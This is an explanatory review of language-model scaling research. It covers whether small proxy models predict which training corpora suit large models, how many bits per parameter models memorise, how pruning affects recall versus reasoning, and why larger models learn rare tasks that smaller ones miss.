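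| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| HellaSwag (endings) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
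| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

The gains in maths are less useful than they look. Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that the small models predict which corpus gives the large model the lowest loss on correct solutions, not which corpus lets it solve the most problems. When Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the number of problems solved, decision accuracy in maths stayed near chance whichever measure they used for the small models. In programming, changing the small models' measure did help predict the number solved, and decision accuracy reached about 80%.

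Researchers can also reduce the noise directly. Averaging each model's score over its last few saved copies raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Removing questions can help too. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and the 16 with the best ratios ranked corpora more reliably than the whole test, by 2.6 points. Some subjects may be noisy because they contain bad questions. Earlier reviewers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

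### Predicting reasoning scores

Reasoning benchmarks are especially hard to use with small models, which get almost nothing right. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one model with a billion parameters drifted down as it trained on more text, while larger models improved steadily. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that experiments with tiny models tend to be inaccurate when developers optimise a data mixture for maths and code together.

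*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduces rBridge, a method that measures how well a small model predicts, token by token, the reasoning a leading model wrote for each problem. The small model doesn't have to solve the problems itself. Tokens count for more when the leading model was more confident about them, which is meant to give a step such as "sum modulo 9" more weight than a line break or a turn of phrase.

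rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on the 25 corpora of Magnusson and colleagues, using models with under 100 million parameters. It used at most a hundredth of the compute that the best alternative needed for the same accuracy. But this result covers only two fairly easy benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 and a harder version of MMLU because even the billion-parameter target models had noisy results on them.

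They did use harder benchmarks with larger targets, but all the models were trained on the same data, so these tests did not compare corpora. They compared a billion-parameter model with targets of 13 billion and 32 billion parameters after every 250 billion tokens. Across six benchmarks, the small model's own accuracy explained on average 30% of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy, while rBridge explained 87%. The same measure without the weights also explained 87%, so nearly all of the gain came from using written-out reasoning.

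This test is weaker than it may seem, because both models improve as they train on more text, so any measure that improves smoothly during training will follow the large model's accuracy fairly well. Such a measure may still be unable to tell a good corpus from a bad one. Koh and colleagues tested whether rBridge could do so at 7 billion parameters, but with only two corpora. rBridge correctly identified the better one on all five benchmarks, but it predicted 54% accuracy on CommonsenseQA when the actual accuracy was 45%.

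Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, improved on rBridge for the same 25 corpora. Their best measure checks how often the next token of a worked solution is among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. Models with 4 million parameters reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. The team chose this measure from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so it may do somewhat worse on new corpora. The ten benchmarks used for the ranking don't test hard reasoning, and Patel and colleagues know of no comparable set of models for benchmarks that do.

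### When good text is scarce

All of these experiments treat a corpus as large enough for the whole training run without repeating any text. In practice, the best text is often scarce, so developers mix it with ordinary web pages and train the model on it several times. This repetition is another reason a small experiment can give misleading results. If a run on 10 billion tokens takes 20% of its text from a Wikipedia collection of 117 million tokens, the model trains on the collection about 17 times. In a trial run with the same mixture but a sixteenth of the tokens, the model trains on it only about once, so the trial doesn't show the effect of repeating the articles.

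*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by also cutting the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth, which restores the 17 readings. The trial runs used the same model as the full run, with shorter training. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the ordinary trial misjudged the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, and the corrected trial by 10. With a 30-million-parameter model, however, the corrected trial did worse than the ordinary one. Extrapolating from four ordinary trials of different lengths also worked well for the largest model, but used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

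The best number of passes over a dataset also depends on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports that a 50-million-parameter model did better after 16 passes over a collection of mathematical text than after 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a lower loss than 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5, and took half the training. For a collection of legal text, using the number of passes that was best for an 80-million-parameter model would have raised the larger model's loss by 2.5.

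Wang and Kanamori got better results by keeping a shortlist. They used the trend across three small model sizes to choose three of seven options, then tested those three on a model with 520 million parameters. For both medical and legal text, the shortlist included the option that was best at that larger size. They estimate that this takes 66% less compute than testing all seven on the larger model. A shortlist seems sensible for choosing corpora too, since a method that gets 80% of pairs right is better at eliminating bad options than at finding the best one.

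### Targets beyond a billion parameters

The largest target in DataDecide took 7.1 × 10^20 operations to train. Chinchilla took about 800 times as many in 2022, and the largest models with publicly known sizes now have around a trillion parameters. The open tests with larger targets compare very few options. For example, *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose a data mixture for a late stage of training, then used that mixture on a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a hand-tuned one. This shows that the mixture still worked well at twice the size, but doesn't show whether it was still the best.

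Rankings of training data may change when the small and large models differ more in size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best mixture for larger models contained more knowledge-rich text and less maths and code. A maths-heavy corpus could therefore rank higher in tests on small models than it would on large ones. If the shift is steady, developers could measure it at several sizes and allow for it, but they would miss it if they tested at only one size.

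Nobody has published a test of whether small models can rank many corpora for abilities that billion-parameter models lack, such as solving hard maths problems reliably. It is also unclear how much of a ranking still holds after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Koh and colleagues included a short stage of such training in one experiment, but again with only one source of data. Companies that train much larger models also use small ones to choose their data, but a large model's success shows only that the chosen corpus was good enough.

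## Factual knowledge and multi-step reasoning

Larger models may do best on more knowledge-rich training text because a model needs its size mainly to store facts and can learn to reason with far fewer parameters. If so, a small model would be a poor proxy for a large model's factual knowledge, but perhaps a decent proxy for its reasoning.

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that, for a fixed training budget, the best balance between model size and amount of text depended on the test. It leaned toward more parameters for every set of knowledge questions and toward more data for every programming test. The researchers formed this hypothesis on some of the tests and confirmed it on others they had set aside.

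### Counting the bits in a model

An ordinary quiz is a poor measure of how much a model has stored, because nobody knows how often each fact appeared in the training text or which answers the model could have guessed. Researchers therefore train models on invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented up to 10 million people for their main experiments. A program randomly chose each person's name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, so a model could only memorise them.

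The amount a model has stored depends on how much better it does than guessing:

bits stored = log2(number of possible values × probability the model gives to the right one)

There were 263 possible employers. A model that gives the right one a probability of 100% has stored log2(263), or about 8 bits. One that gives it 50% has stored about 7 bits, and one that gives every employer the same probability has stored none. All of a person's attributes, not counting the name, add up to 47.6 bits.

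Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. Their depth and width made little difference, and none stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter of a finished model from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce its capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

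In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead of facts. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string 704. The models memorised small collections of strings completely. With larger collections, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the amount in 36,000 strings.

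Other designs give other values:

| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented biographies, 1,000 encounters with each fact | 2 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented biographies, 100 encounters | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.6 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) | A random number for each pair of numbers | 2.9 |
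| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | 0.78 |

Part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what the researchers counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and attributes, but a model trained on biographies also has to learn the sentences that contain the facts, and to tie each fact to a name in a way that lets it answer a new question. For random strings, the count includes every token, and the model only has to reproduce the string.

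The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a set of 36,000 strings would have been repeated about 57,000 times. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each cause contributes. Within each experiment, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and this relationship seems safer to extrapolate than any particular constant.

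Suppose that a fact takes 50 bits, about as much as one of the invented biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, the most that a model can hold is

10 million parameters × 2 / 50 = 400,000 facts

1 billion parameters × 2 / 50 = 40 million facts

A real model would hold fewer facts, because it also needs parameters for grammar and everything else, and because most facts appear in its training data far fewer than 1,000 times. The count would be higher for facts that take fewer bits, such as a founding year, which takes about 9.

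### Facts in real models

The link between size and knowledge also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Bojie Li, whose test of obscure facts showed no improvement over time at a given size, fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The test is somewhat biased towards this result, because Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. But there were only six reference models, and the trend holds across models from 19 developers.

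In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than the number used for each token (R² = 0.41). Letting a model reason at length before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and it didn't help in 12 of them. More computation may help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones.

### What models lose when they shrink

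In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested whether pruning harms a model's recall more than its ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned four models with 13 billion to 33 billion parameters, removing the weights that seemed to matter least. The models then answered factual questions, either from memory or with a passage that contained the answer. In one test the passage gave a made-up answer, so a model that relied on its memory would get the question wrong. In other tests, the prompt showed 32 lists of numbers, each list with a label, and the model had to work out the rule and label a new list.

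The table gives the largest share of weights that Jin and colleagues could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a passage | Memory or prompt | 60% |
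| Passage with a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Simple linear rule from examples | Prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree from examples | Prompt | 70% |

A pruned model is a damaged large model, which may not behave like one that was small from the start. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes from the OPT family, each trained separately on the same amount of text. This comparison is more relevant to anyone who uses small models as proxies for large ones. Going from 30 billion to 13 billion parameters was enough to reduce accuracy on questions answered from memory by more than 5%. When the prompt included a passage, the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest model's.

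Researchers have conjectured that a model needs more parameters to store more unrelated facts, but needs only a fairly small set of parameters to learn from examples in the prompt, whatever the examples are about. Measurements of bits per parameter support the part about facts.

Finding an answer in a passage is very different from solving a maths problem, and later studies of how compression affects reasoning have conflicting results. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that pruning and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, harmed knowledge more than reasoning. *UniComp* (2026) found the opposite in two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag held up fairly well under compression, but their scores on GSM8K and competition maths fell sharply.

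The results conflict partly because the studies measured knowledge differently. *UniComp* used multiple-choice tests, which only require a model to recognise the right answer, while Jin and colleagues made their models produce it. That doesn't explain why maths performance fell so much. One possibility is that small errors add up over a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets all of 50 steps right 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%, although accuracy on one-step questions would fall by only two percentage points. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning lowered a model's score by 1.9 points on school maths but by 14.0 on the harder AIME, an American competition.

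Scores after pruning can also overstate a model's ability. Developers often train a pruned model a little further to repair it. According to *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), they mostly used GSM8K for this, and the repaired models did reasonably well on GSM8K but often gave nonsensical answers to other questions.

It also matters which weights are removed. Some researchers remove whole layers rather than scattered weights. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer could sharply lower scores in maths and programming, while summaries stayed about as good as before. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), removing one layer eliminated much of what a 7-billion-parameter model gained from reasoning for longer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found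 that the middle and deep layers mattered most for school maths.

### Layers as steps

A transformer passes each token through its layers in order, and each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. If a prompt sets a = 6, b = a, c = b and d = c, and asks for d, the obvious method is to look up d, which leads to c, then to b, then to a. With this method, a wider layer could store more, but it couldn't look up b until an earlier layer had looked up c. A model can take shortcuts, such as combining several links of the chain at once, but long chains still take several layers.

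A model can use the same parameters for more than one step of reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with looped models, which send their tokens through the same layers repeatedly. When adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing anything down, a model with 12 different layers got every sum right, and a model with one layer got practically none. A model that ran one layer 12 times got at least 99.6% right, with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters. On artificial school maths problems, a one-layer model scored 24.5%, while a model that ran one layer eight times scored 73.2%, the same as a model with eight different layers.

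They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The full model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters.

| Layers | Facts from memory | Questions with a passage | Maths word problems | Following chains of assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 different | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 different | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, used twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
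| 4 different | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, used six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Using four layers six times closed 52% of the gap to the full model in recalling facts and 77% of the gap in maths. On chains of assignments like the one above, the looped model beat the full one. That result fits the hint from TinyStories that depth helps a model keep track of a story. But looping doesn't save computation, since running four layers six times takes as much as running 24 different ones.

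The division between facts and reasoning is less clear than these rows suggest. Looping also helped with facts, and one variant reversed the pattern. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers of a 12-layer model, it closed 94% of the gap in facts but only 62% of the gap in maths. The result on artificial tasks is therefore much more convincing than the claim that looping favours reasoning in language models generally.

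A model can also get extra steps by writing out its reasoning. Each new token takes another pass through the same layers, and the model can read what it has already written. This lets a small model carry out calculations much longer than its number of layers would allow in one pass. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model can in principle imitate this process.

### Small models that do competition maths

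In June 2026, researchers at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, released a 3-billion-parameter model that makes good use of those extra steps. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with much larger models, including DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 94.3 | 94.2 |
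| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 82.4 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a small network can hold the procedures for reasoning, but that broad knowledge needs many parameters. They report no score on plain factual questions answered without search, which would test this conclusion best. Their closest benchmark is GPQA-Diamond, whose questions require reasoning as well as knowledge.

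Results for other models suggest that the gap in plain recall would be much wider. Li's fitted line gives about 32% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 69% for one with 671 billion. *Encyclo-K* (2025) is a knowledge test that covers 11 fields. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose relative of the programming model that VibeThinker-3B started from, scored 17.75 on it. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a predecessor of V3.2, scored 49.78. Some of that gap may arise because the DeepSeek model reasons before answering and the Qwen model doesn't.

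However, VibeThinker-3B trails DeepSeek V3.2 by almost as much on the harder programming test as on science, so its scores don't separate clearly into reasoning and knowledge. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored 76.2 on GPQA-Diamond but 84.0 on AIME 2026, so what a model learned in training evidently matters as well as its size.

Giving the model more computation provides better evidence. Xu and colleagues had it attempt each problem 32 times, check its own key claims and choose the best-supported answer. On HMMT, another maths competition, the score rose from 89.3 to 95.4, which means 57% fewer errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, it rose from 70.2 to 72.9, or 9% fewer errors. This is roughly what we would expect if many of the remaining science errors came from missing facts.

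### Borrowed reasoning and narrow tests

Small reasoning models seldom learn to reason on their own. VibeThinker-3B first trained on solutions from stronger models, which wrote several for each problem; the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. The model then practised by itself, with rewards for correct answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters similarly got their ability to reason at length from the largest models in the family.

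This doesn't undermine the claim that 3 billion parameters are enough to carry out the reasoning, since no teacher helps during the test. But it leaves open whether a model of that size could have discovered the methods by itself. If a small model trained from scratch shows no reasoning, it may have failed to learn the methods rather than lacked the capacity to use them. The proxy measures that score small models on a leading model's written solutions avoid part of this problem, because the small model doesn't have to find a solution.

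Narrow tests may also overstate these models' ability. AIME has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that a single model's score can differ by as much as 15 points between two random seeds. It adds that some reported gains appear only in Qwen models and come from their original training, not from the method under test. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, which removes most of the random variation, but their model is built on Qwen. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that the scores for the other models come from published reports and leaderboards, not from one shared set-up, so differences of a point or two mean little.

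AIME has also become so easy that it no longer separates good models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists at least 14 models that solved 28 or 29 of 30 AIME problems, about the same as VibeThinker-3B. Models that tie near the maximum score could still differ greatly in ability. The near-tie on olympiad maths is stronger evidence, because neither model is close to a perfect score there.

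Test questions can leak into training data too. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared wording with the tests, but this kind of filter can miss a reworded problem. They also tested VibeThinker-3B on programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, whose problems are much less likely to have leaked. It passed 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6, a far more general model. This doesn't show that VibeThinker-3B is the better programmer overall, because contest problems suit a small model better than almost any other programming task. They are short, state everything the solver needs and have answers that a computer can check.

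## Rare tasks that only larger models learn

VibeThinker-3B might never have learned its methods without solutions from stronger models. A small model can fail to learn a task it has enough parameters to carry out, just because the task is rare in its training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out why this happens in a simplified network and then looked for the same pattern in language models.

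### Undertrained or too small

A small model with a higher loss than a large one may only need more text, or it may be unable to catch up however much text it gets. To tell which, Huang and colleagues compare the large model's actual loss with the small model's loss floor, the lowest loss it could approach with unlimited text.

With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.53 after training on 20 billion tokens. Two smaller models compare with it as follows:

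| Parameters | Loss after 20 tokens per parameter | Loss floor with unlimited data | Can it reach 2.53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 2.73 | 2.27 | Yes, after about 48 billion tokens |
| 100 million | 3.44 | 2.61 | No |

The dividing line is at about 137 million parameters. Above it a model is merely undertrained, and below it the model is too small.

This argument assumes that the formula still holds after unlimited training, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. The loss is also an average, so the formula doesn't show what the smaller model fails to learn.

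### Which features a small network keeps

To find out, they built a network that learns several tasks at once. Its input is a list of random numbers, and each task is to calculate certain weighted sums of them, called features. Features differ in strength, which is how much they contribute to a task's output. All the tasks share one layer of N units, but each has its own output layer. Since different tasks use different features, learning one task doesn't help with another.

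The shared layer can pass on only N features. Huang and colleagues proved that the total loss is lowest if these are the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose two tasks each have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The table ranks the features for two mixtures of the tasks.

| Rank | Common task 95%, rare task 5% | Utility | Common task 85%, rare task 15% | Utility |
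|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first feature | 0.950 | Common, first feature | 0.850 |
| 2 | Common, second | 0.238 | Common, second | 0.213 |
| 3 | Common, third | 0.106 | Rare, first | 0.150 |
| 4 | Common, fourth | 0.059 | Common, third | 0.094 |
| 5 | Rare, first | 0.050 | Common, fourth | 0.053 |

With the 95/5 mixture, a network of width 4 uses all its units for the common task and never learns anything about the rare one. It would learn part of the rare task if it had a fifth unit, or if the mixture were 85/15, where the rare task's first feature ranks third. With the 85/15 mixture, the network of width 4 captures 61% of the rare task's total strength instead of none, while its share of the common task falls only from 87% to 83%.

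The same network could learn the rare task's first four features if it trained only on that task, so its failure isn't due to a limit on what four units can express.

The order in which a network learns features depends on each task's complexity as well as its frequency, because a complex task spreads its strength over many features. Some features of a common but complex task can rank below the main feature of a rarer, simpler one. When Huang and colleagues varied both complexity and frequency, the network learned some features of rarer tasks first, and utility still predicted the losses well.

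Most of their experiments used 32 tasks and 100,000 training steps. When they extended training to a million steps at six widths, the tasks that had not fit in the shared layer still did not improve. In the simplest version, where each task had only one feature, a network of width N appeared to learn the N most frequent tasks, judging by the widths tested.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already proposed such a ranking in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suggested that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with those they use most often. If the frequency of use follows a power law, so does the loss. Huang and colleagues also describe what happens to a rare task during training.

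### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

A batch that contains the rare task moves the shared units slightly towards the rare feature. The next batches contain only common tasks. If the network is too narrow to learn these fully, it keeps making errors on them, and correcting those errors moves the same units back. By the time the rare task appears again, the network has lost most of what it learned about it, and the process starts over.

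A wider network has units to spare after learning the common features. The common tasks then produce only small errors and small updates, so the network retains more of what it learned from one rare example until it sees the next. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of these updates has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the common signal the network has not yet captured, so reducing that signal 100-fold lowers the limit 10-fold.

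The smallest possible case has one unit and two tasks. If the unit has mostly learned the common task, each further step on that task shrinks its small alignment with the rare one by a constant factor. After G such steps, the share that remains is about

(1 − 2 × learning rate)^G

At a learning rate of 0.01, 82% remains after 10 steps but only 13% after 100. In a simulation with a second unit, each unit specialised in one task and the network kept both tasks.

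Even a network that learned the rare feature would eventually forget it while training on the common tasks if the feature's utility were lower than that of the weakest common feature in the layer. Each extra unit in the layer lowers the utility a feature needs to be kept.

To test whether forgetting matters, Huang and colleagues changed the gap between rare examples without changing their total number. They withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. At the frequency they used, about 0.06%, that means roughly 20 examples every 64 steps or 390 every 1,280. Networks learned less about the rare task as the gap grew, and the decline was much steeper in narrow ones. With the longest gap, a narrow network lost nearly all of what it learned from each batch of rare examples before the next one arrived, while a wide network kept enough to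 build on.

Longer gaps also mean fewer updates that involve the rare task. One batch of 390 examples doesn't move the network twenty times as far as a batch of 20, partly because the training program capped the size of each update. Some of the harm from long gaps may come from fewer updates, but the number of updates doesn't explain why the signal fell between batches in narrow networks and persisted in wide ones.

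Other work on language models also finds that forgetting depends on spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) gave models new training and had them rehearse text they had generated themselves. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models that were already near capacity. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress from their original training when trained further on a narrow subject, while larger models kept more of it.

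### Two invented tasks in ordinary training text

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models, an open family of language models, on up to 210 billion tokens of general text. They call the five sizes 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, although the parameter counts run from 7.0 million to 4.7 billion. The larger models are mainly wider, since all have 16 layers except the smallest, which has 8.

Counting how often a natural task occurs in web text is hard, so the researchers invented two artificial tasks. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example has two of these tokens followed by one of two arbitrary words, which shows whether the first token's value is lower than the second's. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token is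 the one whose value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half went into the training text and half were kept for testing, so a model could pass the test only by working out the hidden values. Examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, the training text for the comparison task contained one example in about 42 million tokens, or 5,000 in the whole run.

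Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. They also got more of the unseen pairs right, so they weren't just memorising examples. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task fairly often went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

The comparison task produced both of the cases described at the start. With roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the task once they reached the same loss on general text, and larger models reached that point sooner. With one example per batch, the small models fell behind one by one, and each one's loss on the task levelled off at a different value. At this frequency, larger models also reached a lower loss for the same compute.

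The spacing between examples mattered here too. The researchers inserted one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Loss was higher with the longest gaps but almost unchanged with shorter ones.

### Features and updates inside the models

The models' internal features followed the same pattern. Models that had learned the comparison task arranged the 100 tokens by value along a single direction in their internal numbers. To confirm that one such model used this arrangement, the researchers replaced a token's position along the direction with another token's, and the answer changed as it should in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they looked for wave-like patterns that earlier studies had found in networks that can do the task. Both kinds of feature appeared sooner in larger models and when the task was more frequent, and models that had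 them did better on the test pairs.

Huang and colleagues also compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09 in the 20M model, while in the 1B model it averaged almost exactly zero and varied by only 0.02. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task's neurons much less in the larger model.

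This is weaker evidence of overwriting than the results on spacing, because a positive average means that ordinary text pushed the small model's neurons slightly towards the task rather than away from it. The large variation from batch to batch probably matters more, since it hid the signal from the few real examples. We would also expect smaller random overlaps in a wider network, because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular when there are more dimensions. This is consistent with the explanation that width helps by providing more room, but it means the measurement can't show that the larger model learned to protect the task.

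The learning rate may also be a problem. All five sizes used 3 × 10^-4, although small models usually do better with a higher rate. A higher rate might have helped them learn the rare tasks. It might also have made them forget faster, since Marek and colleagues found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but require much longer training.

Huang and colleagues list other limits. They tested only two artificial tasks, chose frequencies similar to those of tasks the models learn from ordinary text, and didn't vary complexity in the language models. They also didn't test models larger than 4B or models trained for unusually long. However, the 4M model trained on 210 billion tokens got about 1,500 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain its failure on the comparison task.

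### Other explanations for the advantage of size

A small network might fail at a task because no setting of its parameters would solve it. Huang and colleagues ruled this out for the simplified network, which could learn every task when trained on it alone. It also seems unlikely for the comparison task, which small models learned when it was common enough. It is harder to rule out for modular addition, where only the larger models learned to generalise.

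Large models may also learn more from each example. This fits the results at higher frequencies, where size only made learning faster, but it doesn't explain why small models plateaued at low frequency. Huang and colleagues consider both explanations complementary to their own, which seems right.

A bigger challenge comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. In the simplified network of Huang and colleagues, a layer of width N holds N features and drops the rest. But a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions. It does this by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, and this interference adds to the loss. (It is a different kind of interference from the overwriting described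 above, because it occurs even when training is finished.)

When many directions share a space of width m, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. A typical overlap is about 0.03 at width 1,024 and about 0.016 at width 4,096. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the width should halve the part of the loss that depends on size.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With little superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, much as the utility ranking predicts, and how fast the loss fell with width depended on how the feature frequencies were distributed. With strong superposition, the network represented nearly all the features, but imperfectly. The loss was then roughly inversely proportional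 to width for a wide range of frequency distributions, though it fell faster when a few features were far more frequent than the rest.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The directions in the output layer overlapped about as much as predicted, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell as 1/m^0.91. The same calculation for the Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1.

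A matching exponent is only indirect evidence of the cause. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measurements concern the output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and left out the transformer layers, which do the processing. They acknowledge that these layers must add to the loss, and expect their contribution to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added depth.

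With strong superposition, a small model should have a blurred version of nearly every feature, including rare ones, but under the utility ranking it should lack some rare features altogether. The first account seems more plausible for storing tokens, since real networks hold more features than they have dimensions. The second better fits the small models' plateaus on the comparison task. Both could be true of the same model, because storing a feature takes less room than computing a new one. Shi and colleagues review proofs that, for some families of tasks, a network needs far more width to compute the outputs than to store them. Tasks might therefore still compete for units even when a network's stored features overlap. Nobody seems to have tested the two accounts against each other in the same language models.

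### Raising frequency instead of size

If utility is frequency times strength, a developer can get a small model to learn a rare task by making the task more common. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than training a larger model, but they didn't compare the costs.

The best evidence that it works comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, longer training didn't help, even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The model had enough storage capacity, since at 2 bits per parameter it could have held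 the biographies about nine times over.

Gu and colleagues explain this in much the same way as the utility ranking. A model lowers its loss most by using its capacity where each bit helps most, and below a certain frequency, a bit of web text is worth more than a bit of biography. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should then fall as a power of model size. In their experiments it was proportional to

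1 / (number of parameters)^1.15

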